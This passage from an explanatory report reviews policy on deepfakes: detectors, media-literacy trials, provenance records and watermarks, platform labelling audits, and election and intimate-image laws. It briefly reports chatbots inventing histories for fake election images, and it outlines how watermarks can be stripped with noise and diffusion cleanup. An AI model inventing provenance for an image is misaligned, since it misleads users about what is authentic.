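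RAND's primer suggested limiting access to the best detectors so that forgers could not practise against them. A case from 2018 supports the idea. Researchers reported that people in deepfakes blinked too rarely, and forgers corrected the flaw within weeks. In 2024, OpenAI offered its detector for DALL-E images only to selected testers. But in the same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began publishing open-source tools from its detection programme, the kind of government-funded work that Helmus had considered keeping in reserve.

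Lawmakers then went further in the opposite direction. Since 2 August 2026, California has required the makers of large image, video and audio generators to offer detectors for their own output. The law covers systems with more than a million monthly users, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, which adds that legislators were already considering changes. The European Union's AI Act introduced a similar requirement on the same day. That month the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no public detector, and that only one of the other six offered a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

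These detectors only check whether a file came from one company's products. They can't catch a forgery made with a different generator, and a forger who uses the company's own generator can run them to check whether an edit has removed its mark. Even so, the case for wide access now looks stronger than the case for holding detectors in reserve. Price already limits access to the better detectors, and a foreign intelligence service can afford a subscription more easily than a local newspaper can.

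### Tools for investigators

Helmus's list for journalists and civic groups began with good detectors, and several are now free. The University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-Meter website lets anyone run a file through a range of open-source detectors. The InVID browser extension, which the primer recommended for splitting videos into still frames, has gained detectors for AI-made images and cloned voices through vera.ai, an EU-funded project. The extension's developers reserve some advanced tools for registered journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, a modest form of the restricted access Helmus had in mind. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which began in 2023, passes difficult cases from journalists to forensic specialists, who remain more accurate than the software.

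Reverse search using a whole video is still uncommon, and investigators mostly search one frame at a time. This works well for a shallow fake because it can lead to the original footage, but a fully AI-made clip has no original to find.

Since 2022 it has become harder to follow content across platforms and map the accounts that spread it. In 2023 X ended free access to the data feed that many academic mapping tools depended on. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which newsrooms had used to see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that most news organisations cannot use. TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that offered journalists free detection during the 2024 campaign and gathered the material for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, shut down in January 2025, though it published its code. Helmus had wanted federal research money and the technology industry to pay for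 such tools. But in April 2025 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, cancelled grants for research on misinformation and said it would no longer support work against it that could infringe Americans' free speech.

People without any of these tools may ask a chatbot. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, had AI tools make false evidence of election fraud, such as a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. The centre's Lawrence Norden told Hendrix (2026), in an interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election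 Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that some chatbots invented a history for the picture, tying it to a real event or crediting it to a photographer.

The same chatbots did much better with written claims. All six rejected every election conspiracy theory the researchers put to them, although half their answers contained an error or a bad citation. A chatbot checking a false claim about voting machines can draw on years of published rebuttals, which don't exist for a new image.

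The researchers repeated the image test after California's law took effect, because the law also requires generators to attach machine-readable information about an image's origin. Most chatbots still failed because they did not check for this information, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). The exception was Google's Gemini, which had begun to read the information and tell users when it was not enough to determine an image's origin. Norden noted that the law does not require companies to use a format that other companies' tools can read, so even a chatbot that checks for the information may be unable to read it.

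### Training the public

The primer's evidence that training works against deepfakes came from a 2021 randomised trial by the Korean team that had found deepfake videos more vivid and persuasive than fake articles. The trial compared general media literacy education with lessons about deepfakes. The general lessons were at least as good at strengthening people's defences against both ordinary and deepfake disinformation. However, the trial measured attitudes, and someone who believed nothing at all would get a perfect score. Training should make people less inclined to believe fakes without making them distrust genuine recordings.

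In two survey experiments published in early 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warning did not help participants spot the manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think that any video was fake, including the real ones.

Ternovski and colleagues' participants became more mistrustful but no better at recognising fakes. That result is awkward for Helmus, who accepted that teachers might have to "sow mistrust" in video without a provenance record.

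Newer research suggests that training can work better than a warning alone. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson in a study that recruited 1,200 Americans. Among the 1,112 included in the analysis, those without a lesson recognised 61% of deepfake images. Written tips on common flaws, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this by 7.5 percentage points, and the same tips with example pictures raised it by 13, to 74%. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

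The effect on genuine images is less clear. People without a lesson recognised 84% of them, and people who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80%. The confidence interval for that difference runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test of this was inconclusive. Still, if half the images were fake, overall accuracy would rise from about 73% to 77% with the illustrated tips, so people seem to have learned something beyond general suspicion.

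When fakes are rare, the illustrated tips could cause more errors than they prevent. If the same averages held for 10,000 images of which 100 were fake, the tips would help people catch 13 more fakes but lead them to doubt nearly 400 more genuine images. People scrolling through a feed don't judge every picture, so they would make fewer errors in practice, but the example is a reason to teach people to check the source of an image that matters to them instead of looking for flaws in every image. The benefit also faded. When 764 participants returned two weeks later, those who had taken a lesson were no longer significantly better than the rest. Lessons about merged fingers will also become outdated as generators stop drawing them, just as detectors do.

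Even so, specialists trust literacy more than software. In *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 21 experts rated five remedies for AI-made disinformation from 1 to 7. Media literacy averaged 4.8, watermarks and provenance records 4.2, government regulation 4.1, enforcement by platforms 3.5 and detectors 3.4. The experts were mostly European and the researchers found them partly through one another, so the small gaps are not meaningful, but detectors scored clearly lower than literacy. No remedy scored close to 7, and some respondents worried that the effects of literacy lessons wear off or that the lessons make people distrust everything. The trials have found both problems.

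Federal departments gave media literacy some of the support Helmus wanted, but never set up a lasting programme. The State Department came closest, with its work abroad. Its Global Engagement Center paid for *Cat Park*, a 2022 online game about how disinformation works, but Congress later let the centre close. The Department of Homeland Security had funded some media literacy projects through its terrorism prevention grants. The Department of Education did not develop the tested curricula recommended in the primer, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered its secretary to begin closing it. That July, the department proposed favouring grant applications that teach AI literacy, including how to detect AI-generated disinformation. States, which control most of what schools teach, have done more. New Jersey made information literacy a required part of schooling in January 2023, and California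 passed a law that October to add media literacy to its curriculum.

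## Provenance records, labels and laws

Helmus's fifth recommendation concerns provenance records, which document a file's origin in advance. Detectors and media literacy are instead used to judge files of unknown origin. Helmus hoped that companies would adopt provenance records voluntarily. Many have, at least in part, and governments have since begun to require records and labels by law.

### What a record proves

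To make a provenance record, a camera or program first computes a hash of the file, which is a short number calculated from every byte. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single pixel changes about half of those bits, and nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The camera or program then lists facts about the file, such as the camera model, the time and any use of AI, and signs the list and the hash together with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links that key to a company or a device.

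The viewer's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. If someone has altered the picture or the list, one of these checks fails. An editing program that supports C2PA's standard adds a new signed record and keeps the old one inside it, so a viewer can trace the file back to the camera.

A valid record shows who signed the file and that nothing has changed since, but not that the scene was real. The Russian operators who staged the ballot-tearing video in 2024 could have filmed it on a camera that signs its files and obtained a valid record. The signing can also fail. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken if he used its multiple-exposure mode, and Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

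A missing provenance record doesn't show that a file is fake. Most cameras in use still don't digitally sign their files, and a person filming police abuse may have good reason to leave no record of which device they used. Helmus pointed out that the technology only works if it is active when someone takes the photo.

### Missing records and watermarks

Provenance records are easy to lose because they are usually stored as metadata, not in the image itself. Platforms often discard metadata when they shrink and compress uploads. Even a platform that kept the old record would have to sign a new one, because compression changes the file's hash. A forger can also hide an AI generator's record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file with none of the original's history.

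Watermarks are meant to fill this gap by placing the signal in the pixels or sound. Google introduced the best known, SynthID, in August 2023. One neural network makes changes too small to see, and another learns to find them after cropping, compression and similar edits. Google says SynthID has marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Elite Content Marketer's *AI Content Detection Statistics* (2026). A watermark can also carry an identifier for finding a copy of the lost record in a database.

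A well-designed watermark produces far fewer false alarms than a detector. Suppose it carries 48 bits and the software reports a match when at least 41 are right. Each bit of an unmarked image has a one-half chance of being right, so the probability of a false match is

(C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about three in ten million.

Missed fakes are the bigger problem. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can add noise to a watermarked image and then use a diffusion model to clean it up, which removes many invisible watermarks with little visible damage. Watermarks that alter an image's overall composition survive this better. But a forger can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, and anyone running the original Stable Diffusion code could turn its watermark off by deleting a line. An attacker who learns to copy a watermark can also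 add it to a genuine photograph, which would let a politician caught on camera cite the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

### Adoption and platform labels

Leica released the first camera with built-in support for provenance records, the M11-P, in October 2023, at more than $9,000. Sony, Nikon and Canon added the feature to some of their professional models. In early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone attached records only to pictures edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10 phone, announced that August, signs every photo from its camera app. Adobe had been attaching records to the output of its image generator since 2023, and OpenAI began doing so in February 2024.

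Social media platforms have been less consistent. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* explains that a platform can learn that a post is AI-made from the person who uploads it or from signals in the file. Disclosure depends on the uploader's honesty, so audits have concentrated on the file signals. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 169. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, said that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. The same month *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, in a test that the AI Incident Database has reposted. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

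A second audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Labelling depended heavily on which company's tool made the content. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be attaching C2PA records to its own generator's output.

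These audits are a better guide than the companies' totals. Make Influence's *Content Credentials C2PA* (2026) reports that TikTok says it has labelled more than three billion videos, but that total doesn't show how many it missed. The audits were an easy test, though, because the auditor didn't try to hide anything.

### What labels do to belief

In experiments published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg, David Rand and colleagues tested labels for AI-generated images on more than 7,500 Americans. Some labels described how an image had been made, and others warned that it might mislead. The labels lowered belief in the claims that came with the images, including claims that were not misleading. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain also trusted a headline less when it carried an AI label, even if it was true or a person had written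 it.

A notice that AI was involved is a poor substitute for a notice that something is false. In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social media feed with and without provenance information. The information helped them doubt deceptive media, but an incomplete or invalid record also made them doubt honest media. This could happen often, because so many records are lost before they reach the viewer. Labels appear on only a third of AI posts, so viewers who get used to them may instead take the other two-thirds for real.

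### From voluntary adoption to legal duty

The Deepfake Task Force Act, the only bill the primer supported, never became law. The Senate's homeland security committee approved it, but the full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended in January 2023. In October 2023, President Biden pursued part of the bill's aim by issuing an executive order directing the Commerce Department to study ways to authenticate and mark content. The department's standards institute published its findings in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

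Other governments went further than a task force. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra) counted 71 new laws and policies on false or harmful online information worldwide in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Earlier measures often banned "false information" outright, but since 2023 governments have focused more on rules for platforms, remedies for victims and the origin of content.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers that a post is AI-made, or that it is possibly or suspected AI-made if the evidence is weaker. Users must declare the AI content they post, and nobody may maliciously remove a label. But a service may give a user an unlabelled copy if the user accepts responsibility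 for labelling it and the service keeps a log for six months.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and those that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this to viewers. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to mark content that was circulating before August, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so an anonymous amateur who posts a political deepfake may have no duty to disclose it.

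Legislators delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from January 2026 to 2 August (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026), then amended the act again on 30 September. The amended text (CalMatters, 2026) removes the threshold of a million monthly users, so the act now covers any image, video or audio generator open to the public in California, with a few exceptions. Each provider must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the company, the system, the time and a unique identifier, and must offer a free tool for reading it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest firms.

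The September amendments also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. The legislators reasoned that visible and hidden information might conflict and damage trust. Viewers will therefore depend on platforms to show them what the hidden data contains. From 1 January 2027, a companion law, set out in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data and display it clearly, and will bar them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must offer provenance data.

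The platform duty directly addresses the failures that Indicator found, and it is the part of the Californian law most likely to change what people see. It won't do much about a determined forger, because it covers only provenance data in a widely adopted format, and someone who runs an altered model at home can produce a file without any. California will also forbid websites from knowingly offering models that lack the hidden disclosure, but a forger can use a copy downloaded earlier or from abroad.

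### Election deepfakes in court

Helmus doubted that laws against election deepfakes would survive First Amendment challenges, and in California he has been right so far. The legislature had extended the 2019 law, AB 730, beyond its expiry date, and in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two stronger laws. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue over deceptive AI-made or altered election content that was distributed with malice, generally in the 120 days before a vote. It allowed parody only with a disclaimer. AB 2655 required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label the rest.

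Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, immediately sued over AB 2839. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, California argued that deepfakes threaten fair elections, that corrections arrive too late, and that the law covered only knowing deception likely to cause real harm. Judge John Mendez agreed that the state had a strong interest in protecting elections. But because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and he thought fact-checks, rebuttals and existing laws such as defamation might. In October 2024 he blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The disclaimer it required would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025.

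He rejected AB 2655 the same month, but on the basis of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents states from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post. He therefore did not need to decide the free speech question.

Relying on rebuttal is reasonable when there is time for it, as when Bucks County exposed the ballot video as fake within a day. The case for it is weaker when a fake is released the night before a vote, the scenario that most worried Helmus.

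Minnesota's law has fared better, though no judge had to decide in the first challenge whether it was constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the subject's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Since a 2024 amendment, it has applied in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and, for primaries and general elections, once absentee voting has begun. Kohls sued there too. The state replied that the law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and in January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino found that his labelled parodies fell outside it, so he had no standing. She refused his fellow plaintiff's request to suspend the law because that plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. X filed its own challenge that April.

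Texas's SB 751 has had no comparable test. In 2024, however, the state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring ban on campaign messages that misstated their source. Like SB 751, the ban required intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. SB 751 covers only videos published in the 30 days before an election, so it could not have applied to the Republican committee's March 2026 video of James Talarico.

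None of these laws offered a realistic way to punish the Russian makers of the 2024 videos, a limit Helmus had also foreseen. The federal government used public attribution and sanctions instead.

### AI in American political advertising

No federal law specifically bans deepfakes in political advertising or requires advertisers to label them. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules in September 2024, saying that an existing ban on candidates fraudulently posing as their opponents applies whatever technology they use. That ban is hard to apply to a campaign that puts its own name on the ad, as Ken Paxton's did. The Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required broadcasters to announce the use of AI in political ads, but did not adopt it. A federal law that predates deepfakes also bars broadcasters from censoring ads placed by candidates.

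The rules on phone calls are stricter. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, which generally requires callers to get consent first. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden call, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in June 2025.

State law fills some of the gap. By late 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 28 states with laws on election deepfakes. Many of these laws allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, which explains some of the small notices on the 2026 ads. The California ruling makes even disclaimer laws legally uncertain when the required notice is large enough to drown out the message.

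### Sexual images and the Take It Down Act

Provenance records are less helpful to victims of sexual deepfakes. Chandra points out that these victims need legal recourse against the people who make and spread the images, not only proof that the images are fake. Congress could not agree on political deepfakes, but it passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

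The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

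That duty began only on 19 May 2026, four months after X users used Grok to digitally undress people in photographs. The criminal part of the law applied immediately, and in 2026 an Ohio man who pleaded guilty became the first person convicted under it.

The act has a stronger constitutional basis than the election laws. Courts in several states, including Minnesota and Texas, have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images without consent, because the images invade a private person's privacy and contribute little to public debate. That reasoning applies only partly to forgeries, which expose no private facts, but the humiliation is much the same and a rebuttal does not undo it.

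Critics mostly object to the removal duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that 48 hours is too short to check a request, so platforms will delete lawful material or rely on crude filters. The act protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith and gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, shares these worries and also fears selective enforcement. Critics can point to Trump's remark to Congress that he would use the bill "for myself too" because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The criminal provisions have drawn less opposition, and Congress could have passed them without the removal duty.

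The European Union has also banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, Goodwin reports. The ban can stop a company from offering the software before anyone has used it, whereas the American law applies once someone publishes an image or threatens to.
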